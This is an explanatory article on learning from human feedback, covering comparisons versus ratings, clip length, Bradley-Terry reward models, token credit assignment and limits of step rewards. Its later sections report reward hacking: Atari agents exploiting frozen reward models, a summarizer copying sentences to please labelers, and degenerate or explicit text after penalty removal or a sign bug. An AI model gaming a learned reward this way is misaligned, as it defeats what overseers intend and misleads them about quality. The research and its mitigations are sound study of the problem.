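Even careful annotators can't mark a missing word, because they can click only on words that are there. If "the trial did succeed" should read "the trial did not succeed", there is no wrong word to click. The annotators in the translation study asked for a way to mark gaps and words in the wrong order. The instructions in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) tell people to mark any word that would have to move. They also tell people to mark only what they would change or delete, so omissions have no mark of their own.

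### Which steps can people judge?

People can score a step when it lasts long enough to notice and has a visible effect, like placing a Tetris piece. They can also judge a robot's position at a given moment if the task has recognizable stages, and they can find a wrong word in a finished translation. Scoring steps is also promising for mathematical solutions, because a reader can often check one line before reading the next.

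Single motor commands and the opening words of a summary are still too hard to judge in isolation. Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has many joints and is unlike a human body, it is hard to tell whether a particular action is good, while a longer stretch of behavior lets the person see what the actions lead to. Annotators can mark individual words in a text only because they see the whole output first.

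Even when people can judge a step, they are less reliable at scoring it than at saying whether it is good or better than another. The dog trainers could usually tell good moves from bad ones, but their scores made walking in circles worthwhile. The robot annotators agreed about which moment was better but not about how high to draw the curve.

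## Why ask people to compare rather than score, and how much should they see?

If people agree about which of two things is better but not about what score each deserves, it makes sense to ask them only which is better. The designer still has to decide how much of the behaviour to show them. The two choices are separate, since a person can score a complete run or compare two single frames.

### The trouble with a scale

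The belief that comparing is easier than scoring goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a measuring scale from people's choices between pairs. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, explains that scoring feels hard because a fair score depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have produced, and a rater often knows neither. A rater may not know whether a clumsy but accurate summary deserves a 4 or a 7, but can still say whether it is better than another summary.

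Scores also have to be sensitive and consistent. Suppose training improves a model's summaries from 6.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. A rater who uses whole numbers gives both a 6, so training can't favor the better ones. A rater who uses decimals can record the improvement, but only if a 6.3 means the same on Tuesday as it did on Monday. If the rater's scores vary by half a point, that noise hides the improvement. According to the blog post, comparisons should help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

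Comparisons are also less affected by changes in a rater's standards. The people who rated a virtual dog judged the same move differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. If a rater becomes one point stricter, scores of 7 and 6 become 6 and 5, but the rater still prefers the same output.

Unlike scores, comparisons can go round in a circle. A reader might prefer summary A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its style, and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. The blog post suggests treating the choices as a game between two players, each of whom picks a summary and wins if the reader prefers it. As in rock, paper, scissors, the best strategy is to pick each one a third of the time. This is acceptable, according to the post, because no alternative would reliably do better. A reward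 model that gives each output a single number has to rank the outputs in some order instead.

### Comparisons against perfect scores

While collecting feedback, Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for robot movements. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback did not test this, because they replaced the human judge with a program that knew the task's true reward. They trained reward models either on the program's reports of which of two clips had earned more reward or on its reports of each clip's exact total.

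The exact totals contain more information than comparisons, since anyone who has them can work out which clip scored higher. Yet comparisons worked much better on simulated robots. On Atari video games, the two often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think the scale of the rewards explains the difference. Training a network on totals means reducing its squared errors. Suppose most clips are worth between 1 and 10 points and a few are worth 1,000. Being 10% wrong about a 1,000-point clip adds 100² = 10,000 to the error, while mistaking a 2-point clip for an 8-point one adds only 6² = 36. The network therefore learns mostly to fit the few high-value clips and learns little about how to order the rest. This problem didn't arise in the Atari games, because the researchers had already cut each reward down to little more than its sign.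 They couldn't do the same for robots, because the relative sizes of the rewards matter there.

This is a good argument for training on comparisons when rewards vary widely in size, but it doesn't show that people compare more reliably than they score, because no people gave the comparisons or the scores.

### Students judging translations

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence criticize "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons. The one exception they name is a study that two of them worked on.

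That study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), used 400 German sentences from recorded talks, each translated into English by two programs. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether people agreed with themselves. As in the study of error marking, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

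| Agreement | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same item twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different people, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Different people, keeping only the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Different people, leaving out the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

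People were somewhat more consistent with themselves when comparing than when scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few raters. Agreement between different people was almost the same for both methods. The adjustment for raters' habits subtracts each rater's average and divides by the spread of that rater's scores, so a harsh rater's 3 can count the same as a generous rater's 4. This removes part of the scale problem that comparisons are supposed to solve, and it requires no extra work from raters.

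In their later paper, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence quote the 0.51 and 0.39 for agreement between different people and conclude that the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores is false for translation. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers calculated both figures after dropping at least half the raters. On the full data, the two methods are about equally reliable, and neither is very reliable.

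The students found comparing slightly easier than scoring, rating it 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 is very easy. Those giving scores struggled to weigh one type of error against another and to rate a long sentence with a few serious mistakes, while those comparing struggled when the two translations were similar or about equally bad. The researchers had picked pairs that differed a lot on an automatic measure of quality, so an ordinary sample would probably have contained more of these difficult comparisons.

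Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. They tested how well each model's scores tracked the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference. Next, they used the models to train a translation program that started at 27.0 on BLEU, the word-matching measure.

| Who made the judgements | Correlation with edits (sign omitted): ratings | Correlation: comparisons | BLEU after training: ratings | BLEU: comparisons |
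|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| A formula that used the reference | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings did better, though the gap in BLEU is small and BLEU measures quality poorly. When a formula made the comparisons instead of students, they trailed by at least as much, so careless students were probably not the cause. A more likely reason is that a few hundred comparisons contain little information. Scores for 800 translations order all 800 × 799 / 2 = 319,600 possible pairs, at least roughly, while 400 comparisons order only 400 pairs. This should matter less to a team with tens of thousands of comparisons, like the one that trained summarizers on Reddit posts.

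These results can be reconciled with the robot experiment. Exact totals were hard to learn from there because a clip could be worth 1,000 points, which can't happen when people rate translations on a five-point scale.

How carefully people judge may matter more than whether they score or compare. Kreutzer and colleagues contrast their 800 rated translations with an earlier attempt to learn from about 148,000 five-star ratings of translated product titles by users of a shopping site. That attempt failed, and they blamed unreliable ratings.

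Comparisons have nevertheless become standard for language models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary information. Many interfaces ask for something between a comparison and a rating. An early one for Anthropic's Claude had an eight-point scale that ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and allowed no ties. But developers usually reduce such answers to a winner and a loser before training, which discards how strongly the person preferred the winner.

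### Robots that asked for rankings

Roboticists used comparisons before deep learning, and at first they showed people whole runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* with swarms of small robots in mind. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what reward to give any one robot, or how to demonstrate that robot's part. In their method, the robot performs a complete run and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program then updates its estimate of what the expert likes, uses it to search for a better run, and shows the expert that run next.

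To learn from so few answers, the program needs a compact description of each run. It groups similar sensor and motor readings from the robot and records the share of time spent in each group. The estimated value of a run is a weighted sum of these shares. Suppose two runs are alike except that the robot spends 10% of its time against a wall in one and 60% in the other. If the expert prefers the first, the program lowers the weight for being against a wall.

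In a simulated maze with runs of 2,000 steps, the robot reached the far end after showing the expert an average of 39 runs. Without the learned estimate, the expert had to judge every candidate, and it took 140 runs. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (*APRIL*, 2012) then chose more carefully which run to show next and asked only whether it beat the best so far. About 15 answers were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration. This was true for both Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, where the program had to set drug doses over 12 months. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, they also tried interactive training on a small physical robot, the e-puck.

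Fifteen yes-or-no answers is very few, but in the maze, Mountain Car and cancer experiments the "expert" was a short program. In the maze, it chose the run that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Unlike a program, a person can lose concentration during a 2,000-step run or forget how it began. Both papers also note that a person might like or dislike only part of a run. Ranking the whole run then credits or blames the rest of it too.

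Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked about short snippets instead, because they thought experts would find them more manageable. Most snippets lasted ten steps. Those for a simulated bicycle lasted 300, which was still only a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state, so any difference in how they ended had to come from the riding or from chance. The method also looked for starting states from which two plausible policies would behave very differently, so that the expert wouldn't have to choose between near-identical snippets. This requires restarting the bicycle mid-ride in a chosen state, which is hard to do outside a simulator. In these experiments, too, a program played the expert.

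### One or two seconds of video

Christiano and colleagues used real people and dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. The judges watched two clips of one to two seconds and could choose either one, call them equal or say they couldn't compare them. An answer took three to five seconds on average. At four seconds each, the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot take about 47 minutes. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group did in its studies of whole runs, but used less than ten times as much human time.

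The researchers also tested single frames on the simulated robots and got much worse results. A still picture of a leg in the air doesn't show whether the robot is stepping or falling. Judging a frame is also hardly quicker than judging a short clip, because people need some time to understand what they are looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time people need rises roughly in line with the length of the clip, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

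Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. One reason is that a person gives one short answer per comparison, however long the clips are. A minute of video could give the learner up to 30 answers if it were split into pairs of one-second clips, but only one if it were split into a pair of 30-second clips.

One drawback of short clips is that they don't show what happens next. Suppose one robot moves from 6 metres from its goal to 4, and another moves from 4 metres to 6. Their average distance is the same, but most people would prefer the first because it is heading the right way. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use this kind of example in *SP3O* to argue that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to follow. This can help the learner. In the driving game Enduro, the judges tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the program did better than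 a standard learner that had the game's real score. But people can also guess wrongly or miss the context. In the game Qbert, the program trained on human choices never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing.

Assmus and colleagues worked out how segment length affects their method, which trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards in the segment and then adds a rough estimate of what will follow, multiplied by γᴸ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor and L is the number of steps. Errors in the estimate therefore matter less for longer segments. If γ is 0.99, an error shrinks to 61% of its size when the segment has 50 steps and to 5% when it has 300.

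But longer segments are harder to use for training. The policy has usually changed since it produced the segment, so the method multiplies together a correction for each action. If each action has become 2% more likely, the product is about 2.7 after 50 steps and 380 after 300, before the method limits it. A small experiment in the same paper found that very short and very long segments could both give worse results, and the growing correction is probably part of the reason long ones can.

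*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also varied segment length. Longer segments clearly improved learning in one test, helped slightly in others and made no difference in another. The preferences in these tests came from formulas rather than people, so the results concern how much a learner can extract from a segment, not how well a person can judge one.

The best clip length also depends on the task. *S-EPOA* (2024) used 1.5-second clips of simulated animals, which the researchers judged themselves by written rules. For a running two-legged figure, they looked first at whether its body was upright, then at how fast it moved to the right. A clip of 1.5 seconds is long enough to apply such rules, but someone who can write them could probably also write a passable reward. Backflips are a better test of learning from comparisons, because Christiano and colleagues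 saw no clear way to write a reward for them. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of their time.

### Complete answers from language models

People who judge language models normally see complete answers. The interfaces in Lambert's lecture show two finished responses side by side, or the whole conversation so far. Readers need the full text because they can't tell from one sentence in the middle of a summary whether the summary leaves out the main point. A short clip can be enough to judge walking, since each second looks much like the next.

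Comparing whole outputs works well for a 48-token summary, which takes a few seconds to read. It is impractical for answers of 23,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average on competition problems. An answer that long is roughly 17,000 words and takes over an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and each comparison requires reading two. An answer's length depends on the task, so designers can't shorten it as freely as they can a robot's clips.

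Agreement can be low even for short texts. The students in the translation study judged single sentences with references of 20 to 40 words, and they agreed with each other only a little more than expected by chance. Kreutzer and colleagues cite similar findings from other studies of translation and generated text. Longer answers could raise or lower agreement, since they give readers more evidence but also more qualities to weigh.

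### What "the second is better" leaves out

If a reader prefers the bland summary from earlier to the one with the wrong name, that choice doesn't show the learner whether the reader objected to the name or just likes bland writing. It also doesn't show that the fault is in a single token, or whether the reader thought the choice was close.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either summary was good. A choice between two terrible translations looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. A five-point rating does record this, which Kreutzer and colleagues see as one of its advantages.

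More comparisons can fill some of these gaps. If nine people in ten prefer one summary, the difference is probably larger than if six in ten do. If the learner also sees pairs in which a bland summary loses to a lively one with the right name, it can infer that the name mattered. But this takes many answers, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), and a written sentence can carry far more.

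### Telling the robot what to change

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) let people give the reason for their judgment. A person watches one run and types a remark such as "move farther from the stove".

To use the remark, a program has to connect words with movements. Yang and colleagues trained two networks, one that turns a run into a list of numbers, φ, and one that turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. They gave the networks pairs of runs with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, and trained them so that φ(second run) − φ(first run) pointed in the same direction as ψ(sentence). Adding a remark to a run then gives the position of an imaginary, improved run:

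φ(improved run) = φ(run) + ψ(remark)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the two numbers in each list stand for speed and distance from the stove. If a run is at (0.5, 0.2) and the remark "move farther from the stove" is at (0, 1), adding them gives an imaginary run at (0.5, 1.2). The reward model learns to score the imaginary run above the original, as if the person had compared the two.

The person could also have said "move faster", at (1, 0), but didn't, so they probably valued more distance over more speed. The reward model therefore also learns to score (0.5, 1.2) above (1.5, 0.2). The program turns one remark into several comparisons by drawing several unused remarks from a list.

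Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and made 20 ordinary comparisons in another, and half started with the remarks. On average, they rated the language method 23.9% higher and took 11.3% less time per answer with it, including typing. Nine found the language method time-efficient and only one said so of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient and only six said so of the language method.

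Part of the time saved must come from watching one run instead of two. The method also needs preparation that comparisons don't. Before anyone gave feedback, Yang and colleagues had collected 321 runs of the arm and 496 sentences, many of them written by a language model. Even then, the program couldn't handle remarks about objects that weren't in that data.

A remark gives the reason for a judgement but little else. Training pushes the numbers for every sentence towards the same overall length, so the program learns little about how much farther from the stove the arm should go. Training also applies the remark to the whole run, even if the arm came too close only once. Some language-model developers have asked for written criticism in the same way, but Lambert says that such feedback is harder to collect and that few use it extensively.

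## How does a comparison of whole outputs train single steps?

A person who chooses between two clips gives a single judgment on dozens of steps. To train on these judgments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose as if adding up a hidden reward for each step. They then trained a network to find step rewards that would explain the choices. Language models usually get a single score for the complete text instead, and a second network helps divide the credit among the tokens.

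### From choices to step rewards

The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength w, and the chance that a person picks clip A over clip B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Rewards can be negative, but strengths can't. Christiano and colleagues therefore set each clip's strength to exp(R), where R is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R_A) gives

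P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Only the difference between the totals matters. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the network predicts rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the three steps of clip A, and 0, 1 and 0 for those of clip B. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If the person picks B, training pushes the predicted reward of every step in B up and every step in A down equally, because the loss depends only on the totals.

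Suppose instead that the rewards were 0, 0 and 2 for clip A, and 1, 0 and 0 for clip B. The totals are still 2 and 1, so the prediction is still 0.73. Repeating this comparison wouldn't show which set of rewards is right.

Other clips can distinguish the two sets of rewards. Take a clip that begins with the same two steps as A and ends with a step that has a reward of 0. Its total is 1.5 under the first set and 0 under the second, so its predicted chance of beating B is 62% under the first and 27% under the second. The network applies the same function to every step, so what it learns about a situation in one clip carries over to other clips. But if two things always happen together in the clips, comparisons can't show which of them people liked.

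Comparisons also can't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the prediction doesn't change. This matters when an attempt can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a task with a reward of minus 1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. If the learned reward is plus 1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings, so a robot that fell over had to continue and take a penalty.

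They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. If the totals differ by 10, the plain formula gives the wrong choice a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10. With the allowance, the probability is 0.05 and the loss is 3, so one careless answer affects training less.

### Robots and games trained on predicted rewards

In the experiments, three processes ran at once. An ordinary reinforcement learning method trained the policy to maximize the predicted rewards. People compared clips of the policy's behaviour during this training, and the reward model was repeatedly retrained on all their answers so far.

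On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. People's answers were half to fully as efficient as answers from a program that knew the true reward. On one task, with the Ant robot, people's answers worked much better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. But each result with human judges comes from a single run, and one of the researchers was the judge for two of the tasks.

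With 1,400 answers from the program, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, although nobody had written a potential, the learned reward was better shaped because it was positive for behaviour that usually came before high reward.

The same method taught robots behaviours that had no existing reward. These included the backflips and moving forward on one leg, which a simulated two-legged robot learned after 800 comparisons. The researchers checked these behaviours only by watching them.

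Results on seven Atari games were weaker, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. When the program made the comparisons instead of people, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never reached its level on Breakout or Space Invaders. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of the program's answers that was 40% smaller.

Comparisons also can't teach a learner much about behaviour it never tries. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that comparisons alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games in which random play rarely succeeds. Starting from human demonstrations helped with both games, as it did for the brick-stacking arm. Private Eye also needed automatic comparisons that ranked the demonstrations above the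 program's early play.

### One score for a whole summary

Stiennon and colleagues used the same formula for text but treated the complete summary as a single step. Their reward model started as a copy of the summarizer with an extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Training raised the preferred summary's score relative to the other summary's score.

Training on comparisons of whole summaries still made the reward model sensitive to single words. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also had labelers improve summaries with very small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But the comparisons also gave the reward model a bias towards longer summaries.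 When the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

The summarizer's full reward subtracts the penalty for drifting from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. If training has made a summary 1,000 times as likely as before, its reward falls by 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35 points. The penalty is the only part of the reward that splits into terms for single tokens.

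### One update, token by token

To divide the credit for r among the steps, Stiennon and colleagues trained a value function to predict r before the output was complete. The value function started as a copy of the reward model.

In the earlier example of the failed medical trial, suppose the reward model gives 1 to a true sentence and 0 to a false one. The language model writes "the trial did not fail", which is false. The table, which leaves out the drift penalty, shows how one update could divide the credit.

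| Token | Predicted score before it | Score after it | Change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.49 |
| trial | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.51 |
| did | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.54 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.46 |
| fail | 0.75 | 0 (actual) | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The changes alone are enough to place the blame on "fail". "Not" raised the chance of a good result, because the model would usually have written "succeed" next, and "fail" sharply lowered it. But the changes are unreliable when the value function predicts poorly, as it does early in training. The program therefore combines them with the actual result. Each token's credit is its own change plus 0.95 times the next token's credit, where 0.95 is the setting that Stiennon and colleagues used.

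"Not" gets negative credit here even though it was a good choice. When the model writes "succeed" instead, the same calculation gives "not" a credit of 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about +0.49. If that happens three times out of four, the average credit for "not" is +0.25, which is exactly the change in the table. A single update can therefore assign negative credit to the wrong word, but the average over many samples is right if the value function is accurate.

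The program then makes each token more or less likely according to its credit. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can move the model. The drift penalty adds a small correction, so if the original model gave "fail" a probability of 0.1 and the current one gives it 0.25, the token loses another 0.05 × ln 2.5, or about 0.05. Finally, the program adjusts the value function's predictions towards what happened. Stiennon and colleagues trained their smaller model this way on one million summaries, in batches of 512.

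That model had 1.3 billion parameters, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate references. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on human feedback did better still. About a third of its advantage over an imitation model of the same size came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

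The comparison with imitation isn't quite equal, because the feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to test how much the same effort would have achieved if spent on writing better reference summaries. However, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) successfully reproduced the training method on openly available models of several sizes.

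### Do people add up rewards?

The formula for clips assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues that they don't. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Most people would prefer the second clip, but it has the lower sum because it includes a penalty for the scrape, while the first includes none for the coming crash.

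The paper proposes that people judge by *regret*, the return that a clip's decisions threw away. When chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return the best policy would collect from that point. Take the earlier robots that moved from 6 metres away to 4 and from 4 metres away to 6, and suppose each metre costs 1 point. The first has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. Putting regret into the formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first robot.

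To test this, the researchers taught online participants a delivery game and its rewards, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69 per choice. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57, which means they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the choice people made. Regret was better, but neither formula predicted individual choices well.

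Regret helped more when there was little data. With more comparisons, both methods found near-optimal policies for the game. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward method, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

Summed reward has another weakness when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so it is worth taking. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble loses 0.5 on average and is not worth taking. But in both cases, someone who always picks the clip with the better outcome will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, so their choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. The driving audit had a similar limit, because comparisons of single trips couldn't show what crash rate people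 would accept.

Knox's *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* gives an explanation for why the usual method works. If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the network learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, which should get zero. A designer would get the same rewards, which are easy to learn from, by using V* as a potential.

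This lucky mistake can still go wrong if the estimates for the best actions come out slightly above zero, because the learner can then earn more by never finishing. Knox found that it helps to include clips that continue after the task has ended, where the reward is zero, but still advises against treating these estimates as rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward still appeals because it is simpler to learn. It also cites a 2024 result that the main training method for language models follows from either assumption.

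### Preferences that no step reward can express

Even a person with consistent preferences may want something that can't be written as a sum of step rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state can't express some tasks, including some rankings of whole trajectories. One such task is to pick any direction on a grid and keep moving in it, when the state records only the learner's position.

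A smaller example shows why. A robot lays two tiles, each black or white, and its owner wants them to match. The robot's state doesn't record the colour of the first tile. Let b₁ and w₁ be the rewards for a black or white first tile, and b₂ and w₂ the rewards for the second. The two matching pairs together earn

(b₁ + b₂) + (w₁ + w₂)

and the two mismatched pairs together earn

(b₁ + w₂) + (w₁ + b₂)

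These totals are equal, so the two matching pairs can't both score higher than the two mismatched ones. A person could easily choose between photographs of the finished tiles, but a reward model that adds up separate step rewards can't fit those choices, no matter how many it is trained on.

The solution is to let the reward depend on earlier steps. If the state includes the first tile's colour, the designer can reward a second tile that matches. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reward network could read the whole sequence of observations, although for Atari they used only the last four frames. Text doesn't have this problem, because the state already contains everything written so far.

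The proof by Abel and colleagues covers small, fully described environments and does not address how rewards affect learning. They provide an efficient method for finding a suitable reward when one exists. But tasks that no reward can express don't seem to be rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a few states and actions, some of the sets were inexpressible under almost every setting they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more practical classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks in which the designer cares about risk.

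### Learned rewards have loopholes too

If a learned reward can be wrong, comparisons may seem only to move the problem of specifying a reward from a formula to a network. Good evidence supports this worry. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score. It repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the game's goal.

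Ibarz and colleagues tested the problem more directly. They used reward models from their most successful runs, without updating them further, to train new programs from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The reward models had been good enough for the programs they were trained alongside, but the new programs learned behaviour that the comparisons hadn't covered.

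The fix in both cases was to keep asking people for comparisons during training. Once a program starts using a loophole, its clips show the behaviour and people can reject them. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. Comparisons have an advantage over a written reward here, because the judge only has to recognize the bad behaviour, not work out which term of a formula caused it.

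Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't help if people choose the wrong thing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer on 60,000 human choices, each the best of four summaries, and kept collecting choices during training. The model learned to copy 71% of its sentences straight from the original post on Reddit and 98% from the original article on news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

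Copying has an advantage, since copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate references. The researchers had told labelers to penalize false statements and hadn't mentioned copying, but they suspected that labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned what the labelers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

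Collecting data constantly had made it hard to spot such habits in time. In the later study, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers carefully and discussed difficult cases with them. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

### How much drift to allow

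A reward model is also unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data, and the drift penalty addresses this weakness. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, using a program that rated sentiment, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

With the penalty, they note, the best possible policy has a simple form:

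π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A smaller β makes high rewards count for more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the danger with an example in which the worst output gets the highest reward. A model has three possible outputs with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. If only the third output has that feature, at full strength, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

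| β | Probability of the worst output | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward increases with each row of the table, but quality rises and then falls. Before training, the flaw hardly mattered because the model rarely wrote the third output. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality rise and fall in the same way when they trained against an early reward model and weakened the penalty.

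The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in the right direction. In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labelers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned overnight to write fluent, sexually explicit text.

Newer methods haven't removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, including direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The pattern even appears when a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

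That paper also gives a theoretical reason to combine several reward models, since an output that scores well because of one model's error may not score well on the others. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a whole set of plausible rewards that are reasonably well correlated with the true one. Neither approach would have caught the copied sentences if every reward model had learned from the same labelers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends testing the finished model with new human judgements and with prompts designed to expose its faults, rather than relying on the reward model's score alone.

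## What does feedback on the whole output cost in learning?

Even a reward model that scored every summary perfectly would give the learner only one number per summary, and the longer the text, the harder it is to tell how much any one token contributed to that number.

### Why noise grows with length

Suppose a model is learning which of two names to write in a summary, and the right one adds 0.2 points more than the wrong one. The other tokens also change from one attempt to the next. Assume that each token's contribution varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances add up, so the score of a text with H tokens has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √H. To measure the average score for each name with a standard error of 0.05, the model needs this many attempts with each:

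(0.2 × √H / 0.05)² = 16H

| What the score covers | Standard deviation of the score | Attempts with each name |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 0.2 | 16 |
| 48 tokens | 1.4 | 768 |
| 500 tokens | 4.5 | 8,000 |
| 23,000 tokens | 30 | 368,000 |

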